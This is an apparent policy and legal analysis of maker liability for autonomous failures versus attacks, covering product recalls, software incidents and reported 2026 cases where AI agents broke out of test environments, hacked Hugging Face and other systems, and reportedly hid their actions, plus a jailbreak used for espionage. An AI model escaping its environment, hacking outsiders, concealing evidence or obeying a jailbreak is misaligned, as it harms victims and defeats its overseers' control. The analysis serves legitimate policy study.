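Two people died because their devices ran out of power and could not deliver a shock. One of the deaths was in the US, according to the FDA's recall notice, reposted in MedWrench's *FDA Alerts*. The FDA gave the recall its most serious rating, and Payne (2016), in *Class 1 Recall*, reported that it covered 251,346 devices in the US. Crotti (2016) cited a newspaper report that St. Jude kept selling the older devices for 17 months after learning of battery problems. The company said it would have recalled them earlier if it had known of the danger.

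The security problem became public in August 2016, when an investment firm betting against St. Jude's shares claimed that attackers could interfere with St. Jude devices. A year later, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US. Without the update, an attacker close to a patient could have used widely available equipment to change the heart's pacing or drain the battery. Nobody was known to have done so, but the FDA still treated the update as a recall.

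An attack could therefore have caused much the same injury as the lithium clusters, by draining a patient's battery. But the products were different, and so were the risks of the remedy. Installing the new software took about three minutes at a clinic and carried an estimated 0.003% chance that the pacemaker would stop working altogether. If all 465,000 patients had received the update, about 14 would have lost a working device. The FDA had good reason to let doctors and patients weigh that risk against an attack that might never happen.

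The FDA criticised the company's handling of both problems in a single warning letter in April 2017, after Abbott had bought St. Jude. The agency found that the company had underestimated the battery danger and had not properly considered an outside security assessment from 2014. It faulted the company for poor security even though exploiting the flaws would require an attacker.

The battery defect cost St. Jude more in one respect, because in 2021 the company paid $27 million to settle US government allegations that it had knowingly sold devices with faulty batteries to patients in public health programmes. As in the Toyota case, the government objected both to the defect and to what the company had allegedly known and concealed.

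### A faulty update and a sabotaged one

Two of the best-known recent failures of business software reached customers through routine updates. In the first, on 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st item of data when it had received only 20. A checking tool missed the mistake, and CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

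The SolarWinds intrusion also used software updates, this time for espionage. Russian hackers broke into the system where SolarWinds built Orion, a network management program, and hid malicious code in its updates. SolarWinds said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). The hackers stole emails and other confidential material from a much smaller group, which included several US government agencies.

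Investors reacted similarly to CrowdStrike's own mistake and the attack on SolarWinds. SolarWinds shares lost almost 40% of their value, and CrowdStrike's fell by more than a third in just over two weeks. Share prices reflect expected sales and legal costs as well as blame, but these falls don't suggest that investors expected an attack to damage a software company much less than its own mistake would.

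The legal claims are harder to compare because the customers lost different things. The cost of a cancelled flight is fairly clear, but a government agency may be unable to put a price on a foreign spy reading its emails. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike update and sued CrowdStrike for more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed and that Delta had been slow to recover. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence. The US transport department also investigated Delta, which had deployed the software, over its treatment of passengers.

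SolarWinds faced legal trouble even though it was a victim. It paid $26 million to settle with investors who said it had misled them about its security. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sued the company and its head of security in 2023. A judge dismissed most of that case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. These suits concerned what SolarWinds had told investors, so they do not show how much it owed anyone for poor security alone.

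### What company directors had to watch

SolarWinds shareholders also sued its directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The suit was derivative, meaning that the shareholders sued on the company's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company. To win, they had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, by either making no real effort to set up a system for monitoring serious risks or knowingly ignoring warnings from one.

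The same court had let a similar suit against Boeing's directors go ahead in September 2021. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight software to push their noses down. The court found that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board failed to monitor airline safety, even after both crashes. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

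The SolarWinds directors had also paid little attention to an essential risk, cybersecurity. The full board never discussed it between October 2018 and December 2020. One committee received a briefing in February 2019 but reported nothing to the board, and a follow-up discussion tentatively planned for January 2020 never took place. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

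Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in September 2022. He found that SolarWinds had at least a minimal system for reporting risks, because two committees were responsible for cybersecurity. Nobody had alleged that the directors knew about the password. He also found no credible allegation that the company had broken the law, whereas Boeing's directors had failed to oversee compliance with aviation safety rules.

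Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to a board's conduct to make its members liable. He quoted an earlier ruling on the hacking of Marriott, a hotel company, in which the judge called the company "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". He contrasted such crimes with failures of food and aircraft safety, noting that the outbreak in a case over contaminated ice cream was at least theoretically within the company's control.

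Glasscock came close to saying here that an outsider's crime matters in itself, but he left the question open and decided the case on the lack of bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. Glasscock's contrast is less clear than it looks, because SolarWinds controlled its passwords and the security of its build system, much as a food company controls the cleanliness of its factory.

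*Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2022) reviews other cases that make it harder to attribute the directors' victory to the hacker's involvement. The court also dismissed a suit against the directors of NiSource, whose gas pipes caused fatal explosions in Massachusetts in 2018 without any attacker. Suits of this kind usually fail, and the Boeing suit was one of the exceptions. Weinstein and colleagues also expect courts to judge cybersecurity cases differently if a company has broken a binding cybersecurity law. If they are right, shareholders may find it easier to sue over hacks as legislatures adopt more security rules.

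### A market crash with two explanations

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. That September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the "flash crash" largely to an automated program that a mutual fund company was using to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. As high-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold even faster.

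On this account, the crash was an autonomous failure because nobody had meant to cause it. Neither regulator penalised the fund company for using the program. Both concentrated on preventing a repeat, and by June 2010 the exchanges had begun to halt trading in individual shares whose prices moved too sharply.

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders and their software would expect prices to fall. This practice is called spoofing. Prosecutors alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

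Sarao's part in the crash remains disputed. Several economists doubt that he made much difference, because he had switched his program off shortly before the steepest fall and had used similar tactics on many other days without causing a crash. The fund company's selling and the high-speed trading were still part of the explanation in 2015, so the crash is best regarded as part autonomous failure and part attack.

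Sarao became a defendant under the new explanation, but the fund company had no penalty to lift. Regulators kept the trading halts, which can limit a sudden fall whatever starts it. Some criticism shifted to the people who should have stopped Sarao. The exchange had questioned him about his cancelled orders before the crash, and critics asked why regulators had taken five years to find him.

### Whether the attacker made the difference

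The main alternative explanation is the difference in harm. Toyota's pedals, St. Jude's batteries and Boeing's aircraft killed people, but nobody is known to have been hurt by a hacked Toyota, a hacked pacemaker or the intrusion at SolarWinds. Judges and regulators who considered only the number of deaths would have reached much the same outcomes. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of whether an attacker's involvement reduces what a maker has to pay.

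Dishonesty is another confound, because it explains some of the largest payments. Toyota's $1.2 billion penalty was for misleading people, and SolarWinds paid investors over what it had said about its security. A maker may have more to conceal when its product fails in ordinary use, because it receives complaints and returned parts before anyone else sees the pattern. With a security flaw, outside researchers may know as much as the maker does and can publish what they know.

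The rules on standing and directors' liability also affected the results, and they apply with or without an attacker. The dates matter too. When Cahen sued in 2015, hacking a moving car was still confined to researchers working under controlled conditions, and SolarWinds was not subject to binding security rules comparable to those for aircraft. Leniency based on the novelty of attacks should fade, as the defence that a crime was unforeseeable does, but Glasscock's doubts about outsiders' crimes do not depend on novelty.

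Recalls show no general leniency towards makers whose products are open to attack. The Jeep recall and the pacemaker update both came before any known injury, and the Jeep recall was issued within days. Toyota recalled only floor mats in 2007 and did not begin its large vehicle recalls until after the San Diego deaths. The fixes for hacking came faster partly because software is usually cheaper to replace than a pedal or an implanted battery. A public demonstration of a hack can also alarm people more than scattered, unexplained accidents.

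The Hyundai and Kia thefts are the strongest evidence that an attacker's involvement can help a manufacturer. The harm was real and well known, and the missing part was standard among competitors, but NHTSA cited the thieves' actions when it refused to order a recall. NHTSA did support a recall of the Jeep, which suggests that it wasn't treating all attacks alike. An outsider could make the Jeep dangerous to the person driving it, whereas the Hyundai and Kia thieves stole working cars and drove them dangerously. On that distinction, the unpatched hospital robot would be closer to the Jeep.

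## AI models that hacked on their own and hackers who used AI models

In most of the product comparisons, people died when the product failed on its own but not when someone attacked it. Recent AI incidents are easier to compare because both kinds involve break-ins at organisations' computers. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into such computers during tests, although nobody had told them to. In other cases, hackers broke in by using AI models or hijacking an AI tool. Politicians in Washington argued mainly about what to require of AI companies after the tests, whereas officials concentrated on the hackers after the other break-ins.

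### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had left a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models broke in to get information they needed for a task, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

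Other companies then reported incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems. Meta said that a mistake in setting up a test had led one of its models to hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. In late September, OpenAI added that its models had entered Australian government systems. Johnson (2026) wrote in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that such hacks had gone from unprecedented to "seemingly routine" within weeks.

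The companies described the hacks as unintended results of testing, and OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected". Anthropic was more critical of its models. Testers had told them they were in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

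The breach must have looked to Hugging Face much like any other intrusion, but it counts as an autonomous failure because no person meant the models to break in. The known harm was unauthorised access to systems and data, which is far less serious than the deaths in the Toyota and Boeing cases. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, wanted a way to hold companies accountable when their mistakes lead to cyberattacks. But he said his company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

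### Break-ins that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

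The hackers had jailbroken Claude, partly by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic's safeguards had therefore failed, but the company's report was mainly about how it had caught the hackers. Anthropic closed their accounts, warned the affected organisations and passed information to the authorities.

Other hackers have since used AI in similar ways. Written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that had used an AI agent against Asian technology firms. The agent could map a target's systems and choose its next tool without waiting for instructions. 葉 mentions another case, in which an AI model guided an attacker into a water facility's control network, where the attacker tried more than 2,800 times to log in with guessed or stolen credentials.

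The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 was far more costly. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using fake job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

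Binance was both the victim and the deployer. In the espionage campaign, by contrast, the hackers themselves used Claude, and the organisations they spied on had no say in how Anthropic protected the model.

### The Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. Lieu cited the Hugging Face hack as a reason to pass it, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. The hack therefore helped Lieu argue for the bill but cannot have prompted him to write it, unless he knew of the hack before the public did.

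The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems they offer to others. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The companies would have to be able to stop such a system, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure, such as suspending some users. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

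Most of the incidents that trigger this power are autonomous failures, such as an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage also triggers it. A hacker's misuse of the system might meet this test, because the developer would not have intended it. The bill also addresses misuse by requiring that companies be able to suspend accounts that seemed likely to break the law.

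The bill counts these incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which its supporters used to promote it. OpenAI could argue that the breach happened during a test, though the government could answer that a test is no longer controlled once the models are inside another company's servers. The bill also might not cover models that a company has not yet offered to customers, since it applies to companies that make the technology available to others.

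The official U.S. House record lists the "AI Kill Switch" bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Rep. Ted Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it before the end of the year in an August interview, which his office posted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### Senator Hawley's inquiry and the White House accord

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over internal communications, technical information and its leaders' reasons for their decisions. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley also accused the company of giving outside investigators too little information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

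Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much broader bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler had already proposed security standards for AI agents, according to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026).

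Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agent attacks on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined his invitation. Hawley argued that AI agents are products, and that a company should be responsible if it recklessly makes one that shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency department. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, also reported his call to hold AI developers to product liability standards.

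Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee did not share Hawley's enthusiasm for new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Rick Scott and Joni Ernst as more concerned about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. Witnesses also discussed hackers, and Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos gave the example of the water facility. Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill he had written with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI both for loss of control and for use as a weapon by foreign adversaries.

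The day before the hearing, President Trump met AI executives at the White House, where several signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and called for layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding". LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the accord's testing regime as voluntary.

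The administration preferred lawsuits to new regulations to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported experts' warnings that US law might not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflict over who would pay. If courts find that no existing rule applies to a model that hacks on its own, the threat of lawsuits would do little to deter its maker.

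In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such a law could matter to an organisation in Hugging Face's position if it had no contract with the company whose model broke in.

### The response to the hackers

After the espionage campaign, the main official demand on Anthropic was for information. The chairman of the House homeland security committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the campaign. The hearing took place on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). In written testimony for the hearing, Google described how it attacks its own Gemini models to find weaknesses, and called protection against prompt injection an ongoing process that needs several layers of defence (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

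Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded to Anthropic's report by demanding that the country make AI regulation a priority. The White House had also restricted new OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks before the Hugging Face breach became public, according to Politico. Officials were therefore willing to make demands on AI companies before any known autonomous hack, but more to prevent danger than to hold a company responsible for a hacker's crime.

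After the theft from Binance, the US government already had a group to pursue and ways to pursue it. The FBI had blamed the same North Korean group, which it calls TraderTraitor, for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The Treasury had sanctioned the wider Lazarus hacking group in 2019, and prosecutors had charged three North Korean hackers in 2021. These measures have not stopped the thefts, and prosecutors cannot easily bring suspects in North Korea to trial. But they let officials respond to an attack without asking who made the AI tool.

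The White House also told prosecutors to go after people who use AI to break into computers or commit other crimes. According to Tucker, the executive order cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That law works much better against the hackers in these cases than against the companies whose models hacked on their own.

### Why hacking law needs a guilty mind

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer knowingly or intentionally without permission. Under the Justice Department policy that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to show that defendants knew at the time why they had no right to enter. Someone who orders an AI system to break into a bank knows this, but the maker of a model that breaks in unprompted usually does not.

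This reverses the pattern in civil law, where a stranger's crime makes the maker harder to sue. In the hospital example, a prosecutor can charge the intruder behind the hijacking, but the misread corridor may involve no crime. The attacker's involvement means that somebody can be convicted, but it does not make the maker guiltier.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticised this result at Hawley's hearing. He suggested taking the long reports on what happened at OpenAI and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the edited text "would read like a criminal indictment" that contained the defendant's own confession.

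Ohm's substitution matters so much because American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit, and they treat the employee's intent as the company's. Courts have no settled rule for treating what happens inside an AI agent as criminal intent and attributing it to the agent's maker. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent did something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute this to the company.

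Substituting a human employee for the model suits some incidents better than others. An employee who broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide the evidence would have a poor defence. But an employee who sincerely believed that a target was part of a simulation, as testers had told Anthropic's models, might not know that the access was unauthorised. Prosecutors would then have to show that evidence had convinced the employee that the target was real, not just that the employee had been reckless in ignoring it.

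Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The hacking law makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but only for someone who first entered the computer intentionally. That offence would therefore be easier to use against a hacker who accidentally crashed a hospital's systems than against a company that never intended any break-in.

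Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its models might hack an outside organisation. After the second, third or fourth such hack, Kajunju argued, another one would be "at a minimum knowing".

This is a stronger form of the foreseeability argument from the civil cases, and it probably goes too far. Criminal law usually treats people as knowing that something will happen only if they are aware that it is practically certain. Four companies' incidents show that models can hack outsiders, but not that the next test will lead to a hack. A company that had fixed the cause of its last incident could say it expected the fix to work. Repeated incidents make it much easier to prove that a company was careless, because it had been warned. They could prove knowledge if a company kept running the same test after seeing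 its models break out nearly every time.

FBI director Kash Patel described an enforcement policy that would spare most model makers. He told Hawley in September that the bureau needed to go after people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime. He said "we can't be punishing people if they created something lawfully" and a criminal then took it and changed it. This reasoning about a criminal's later act is close to Hart and Honoré's. But Hawley had asked about models that went rogue without a criminal. Under Patel's test, the makers of those models would also go unpunished, because they had no criminal purpose.

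Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a careless AI company to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Nelson was not sure that the comparison quite fit AI models. It also supports a civil claim better than a hacking charge, because it describes carelessness rather than intent to harm.

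### Changing the hacking law

An organisation hacked by a model may also have trouble suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act lets some victims sue for their losses, but they must show that the defendant violated it, which again raises the question of intent. Victims also can't sue under the Act for negligently designed software. Hugging Face would probably do better to sue for ordinary negligence under state law. Ohm thought that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices could be used against AI companies.

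He also asked Congress to let people sue AI developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. He proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

Hawley and Murphy went further with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the criminal law too. Under the act, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

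The words "should have known" would largely remove the intent problem for developers. After the summer of 2026, no leading AI company could plausibly deny that its agents were able to hack, so most cases would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. As 葉 describes it, the developer's duty does not depend on who decided to hack. Anthropic could face claims both for doing too little to stop spies from using Claude and for doing too little to contain Claude in a test. The bill would therefore reduce the difference between the two kinds of failure.

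The obvious objection to the new offence is that it could send people to prison for carelessness. American criminal law does this in some cases, such as deaths caused by gross negligence, but it normally punishes a break-in only if the person did something worse than act carelessly. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, had a different doubt. He told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the current hacking law, and that he was unsure amending it would help because such laws are supposed to treat all technologies alike. A maker of ordinary software that spread out of control might reasonably ask why the new offence applied only to AI developers.

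Targeted News Service carried the senators' announcement of the bill on 1 October. LaCasse reported that the senators planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they already had. Neither suggested that the Senate had voted on it.

### Tay, Grok and Raine

Makers have a reason to emphasise an outsider's involvement if it can reduce the blame on them. Microsoft did so in March 2016, when its chatbot Tay began posting racist and other offensive messages on Twitter less than a day after its launch. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He also wrote that Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility.

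Tay's failure was adversary-induced, since users had set out to make it say offensive things. But Microsoft had released a chatbot that learned from strangers on a public website, where somebody was very likely to try this. In his apology, Lee blamed the users for the attack and Microsoft for failing to prepare for it.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions that guided Grok's replies on the social network X. The company promised to publish those instructions, monitor Grok around the clock and prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

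This explanation made the incident sound like an intrusion, but it did little to excuse xAI. The company controlled who could change Grok's instructions, and its promise of better review suggests that the earlier checks were inadequate. An airline could hardly escape responsibility for a crash by blaming an unauthorised repair by one of its own mechanics. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time, xAI blamed an update to its own code that had made the chatbot copy extremist posts, while Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate. The incident could sound more like xAI's error or more like manipulation by users, depending on who was explaining it.

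Microsoft and xAI were addressing the public, but OpenAI made a similar argument in court in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued. In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT in violation of its terms, which prohibited people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent and prohibited everyone from getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

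The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work. Hill (2025) reported in *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* that ChatGPT itself gave Adam the idea for getting around its safeguards. If so, it is hard to call his use unforeseeable. Adam also differs from the attackers in the other cases because he was the person who died. Someone can think hackers deserve most of the blame for what they do with a product without thinking the same of a suicidal teenager.

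California's AB 316 bars developers from blaming the model's autonomy in court but still lets them blame a user's misuse, so a developer has more to gain from attributing a death to misuse. This argument could fail, because a jury could decide that the developer should have expected the misuse.

### Damage, novelty and test conditions

The test incidents led to more demands on AI companies than the theft from Binance did, even though the theft cost about $6.3 billion and nobody has reported a comparable loss from the tests. But the theft is a poor comparison, because the AI tool was only one part of it and the exchange itself had deployed the tool. An AI company whose model had planned and carried out the whole theft on a hacker's orders might have faced much more anger.

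Anthropic's own two episodes, the test incidents and the espionage, make a better comparison. In both, Claude models got into a small number of outside organisations and Anthropic failed to stop them. The espionage may well have been more harmful, since the spies were looking for secrets they could use. Yet the test incidents helped bring about bills that would punish developers, while the espionage led to nothing similar in the months after Anthropic reported it.

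Novelty might explain some of the difference, but it seems not to be the main reason. Courts have not answered the legal question raised by a model that hacks without an order, whereas governments have dealt with foreign hackers for decades. But Anthropic also presented the espionage campaign as the first of its kind. If novelty were the main reason for the reaction to the test incidents, the pressure should have eased as they became routine. Instead, senators proposed criminal liability after several companies had reported such incidents. Repetition seems to have made the companies look more careless, as one would expect from Kajunju's argument.

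The two cases are also less comparable than they look because they happened at different times. By September 2026, models were more capable and four companies had reported autonomous hacks. Days before Hawley's inquiry became public, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone. Kapko reported that Hawley used such warnings to support his inquiry. Some of the pressure on OpenAI therefore came from fear of what later models might do, and that pressure would have been weaker if the same breach had happened in 2025.

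The most serious rival explanation is that the models hacked on their own during tests, where the company had more control. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had built the models, given them their task and controlled the environment they left. It was both maker and operator, so there was no careless outside operator or malicious user to share the fault. Anthropic had less control over the spies, who were customers pretending to be someone else. Anyone who judges makers only by how much control they had would demand more from the company in the test cases, even without being especially lenient towards makers whose products were attacked.

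A test can also count in the company's favour, because companies test models partly to find dangerous behaviour before customers encounter it, and the Kill Switch Act exempts structured testing. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so it had good reason to expect to be protected from it.

Carro and Lagnado's experiment held more of these circumstances constant. Its participants blamed the developer almost as much when a user ordered the bank hack as when the AI system chose it. The much larger difference in the political response may therefore come less from a general belief that a hacker's involvement excuses the AI company than from who was in control and whom the government could punish. A closer test would compare two cases in which the same released model hacks a company and does the same damage, once after an ordinary customer's harmless request and once on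 a criminal's order. The maker would then have equal control over both uses.

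## How the difference affects spending on safety

A maker that expects to pay less after an attack has less reason to spend money on preventing one. In the hospital example, a $5,000 check would prevent an expected loss of $10,000. A maker that bears 90% of the loss would save $9,000 by running the check, which is more than the check costs. A maker that bears only 30% would save $3,000, so it does better financially if it skips the check and leaves the patient at risk.

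Real makers can spend a little or a lot on safety, and damages are only one of the costs they face. They may also lose customers or insurance, and after a frightening attack the government may pay for protection itself.

### A model of the maker's choice

Suppose a maker's products would cause an expected loss of $10 million if it took no precautions, for example because they carried a 10% chance of a $100 million disaster. Spending x million dollars on precautions reduces the expected loss to 10e^(−0.5x) million dollars, where e is about 2.718. Each extra million removes about 39% of the remaining expected loss. The first million cuts it from $10 million to $6.1 million and the second cuts it to $3.7 million, so each million reduces the expected loss by less than the one before.

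The maker bears a share s of the loss, and victims and other parties bear the rest. Its total cost, in millions of dollars, is what it spends plus what it expects to pay:

x + 10s·e^(−0.5x)

The maker should keep spending until one more dollar saves it only a dollar in expected payments. An extra dollar reduces the total loss by 5e^(−0.5x) dollars, the steepness of the loss curve. The maker gains only its share s of that reduction, so it stops when 5s·e^(−0.5x) = 1. Rearranging gives e^(0.5x) = 5s, so x = ln(5s)/0.5.

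The table applies this formula to a maker that bears 90% of the loss after an autonomous failure and 30% after an attack. It also shows a maker that bears the whole loss and so would choose the spending that is best for everyone combined.

| Maker's share of the loss | Spending on precautions | Expected loss that remains | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.2 million | $2.0 million | $5.2 million |
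| 90% (autonomous failure) | $3.0 million | $2.2 million | $5.2 million |
| 30% (attack) | $0.8 million | $6.7 million | $7.5 million |

If the maker's share of the loss falls from 90% to 30%, it spends $2.2 million less on precautions, and the expected loss rises by $4.4 million. If its share fell below 20%, the maker would spend nothing on precautions, because even the first dollar would reduce the losses it expects to pay by less than a dollar.

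The maker expects to pay about $2 million in damages in both cases (90% of $2.2 million and 30% of $6.7 million). Comparing only what makers paid would therefore show no difference, even though attacks caused about three times as much harm as autonomous failures.

The model treats the maker's share as fixed, which suits strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a maker that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose courts defined reasonable care as spending $3.2 million. A maker facing a 90% share would spend that much, because spending less would cost it at least $5.0 million in precautions and damages. A maker facing a 30% share would spend less, because its precautions and damages would then total only $2.8 million. It would spend the full $3.2 million only if its share rose above about 37%. Under this rule, a modest reduction in the maker's share might not affect safety, while a larger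 one could cut spending by three-quarters.

These figures are invented, and the size of the effect depends on how quickly precautions reduce the loss.

### Attackers who adapt and makers who blame them

The model so far assumes that precautions work equally well against accidents and attacks, but an attacker can look for whatever the maker has left unprotected. Suppose an intruder can reach the robot through its wireless link or its control server, and always chooses the weaker one. The maker then has to divide its money equally between protecting the two, and each million it spends removes only 22% of the remaining loss. A maker with a 90% share would spend $3.2 million and still leave an expected loss of $4.4 million. A maker with a 30% share would spend nothing, because its first dollar would save it only 75 cents.

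When a company makes its product more secure, attackers may switch to another company's. The first company then protects itself partly by shifting attacks onto competitors, and it may spend more on security than is best for everyone combined, as homeowners might if each bought an alarm mainly to send burglars next door.

Cheaper attacks should increase safety spending. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. It also quotes an analyst who points out that ransomware gangs used to need a paid team, which limited how many targets were worth attacking. If AI doubled the model's initial expected loss to $20 million, a maker with a 30% share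 would raise its spending from $0.8 million to $2.2 million. The remaining loss would stay at $6.7 million, so the extra spending would only offset the extra danger.

A lower share for attacks also gives makers a reason to describe their own errors as attacks, which could weaken protection against ordinary accidents too. After a $10 million accident, a maker would save $6 million by persuading a court to treat it as an attack. If the maker expected to succeed a quarter of the time, its average share for autonomous failures would fall to 75%, and it would cut spending on preventing them from $3.0 million to $2.6 million.

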